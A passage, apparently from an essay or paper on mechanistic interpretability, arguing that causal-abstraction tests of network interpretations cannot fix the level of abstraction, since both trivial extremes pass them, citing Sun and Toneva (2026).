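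The renamed activations would satisfy all three. Each variable corresponds to its own activation, nothing is left out, and the network's own later layers predict the effect of any combination of changes, so the error would be zero. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) discusses the same case. Under its definition, the network's own circuit always counts as an interpretation of itself, which Sun and Toneva concede is not very useful. At the opposite extreme, if every alignment is allowed, any circuit that produces the output implements a model whose only variable is that output. They conclude that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and the causal test can't determine that level, because both extremes pass it.
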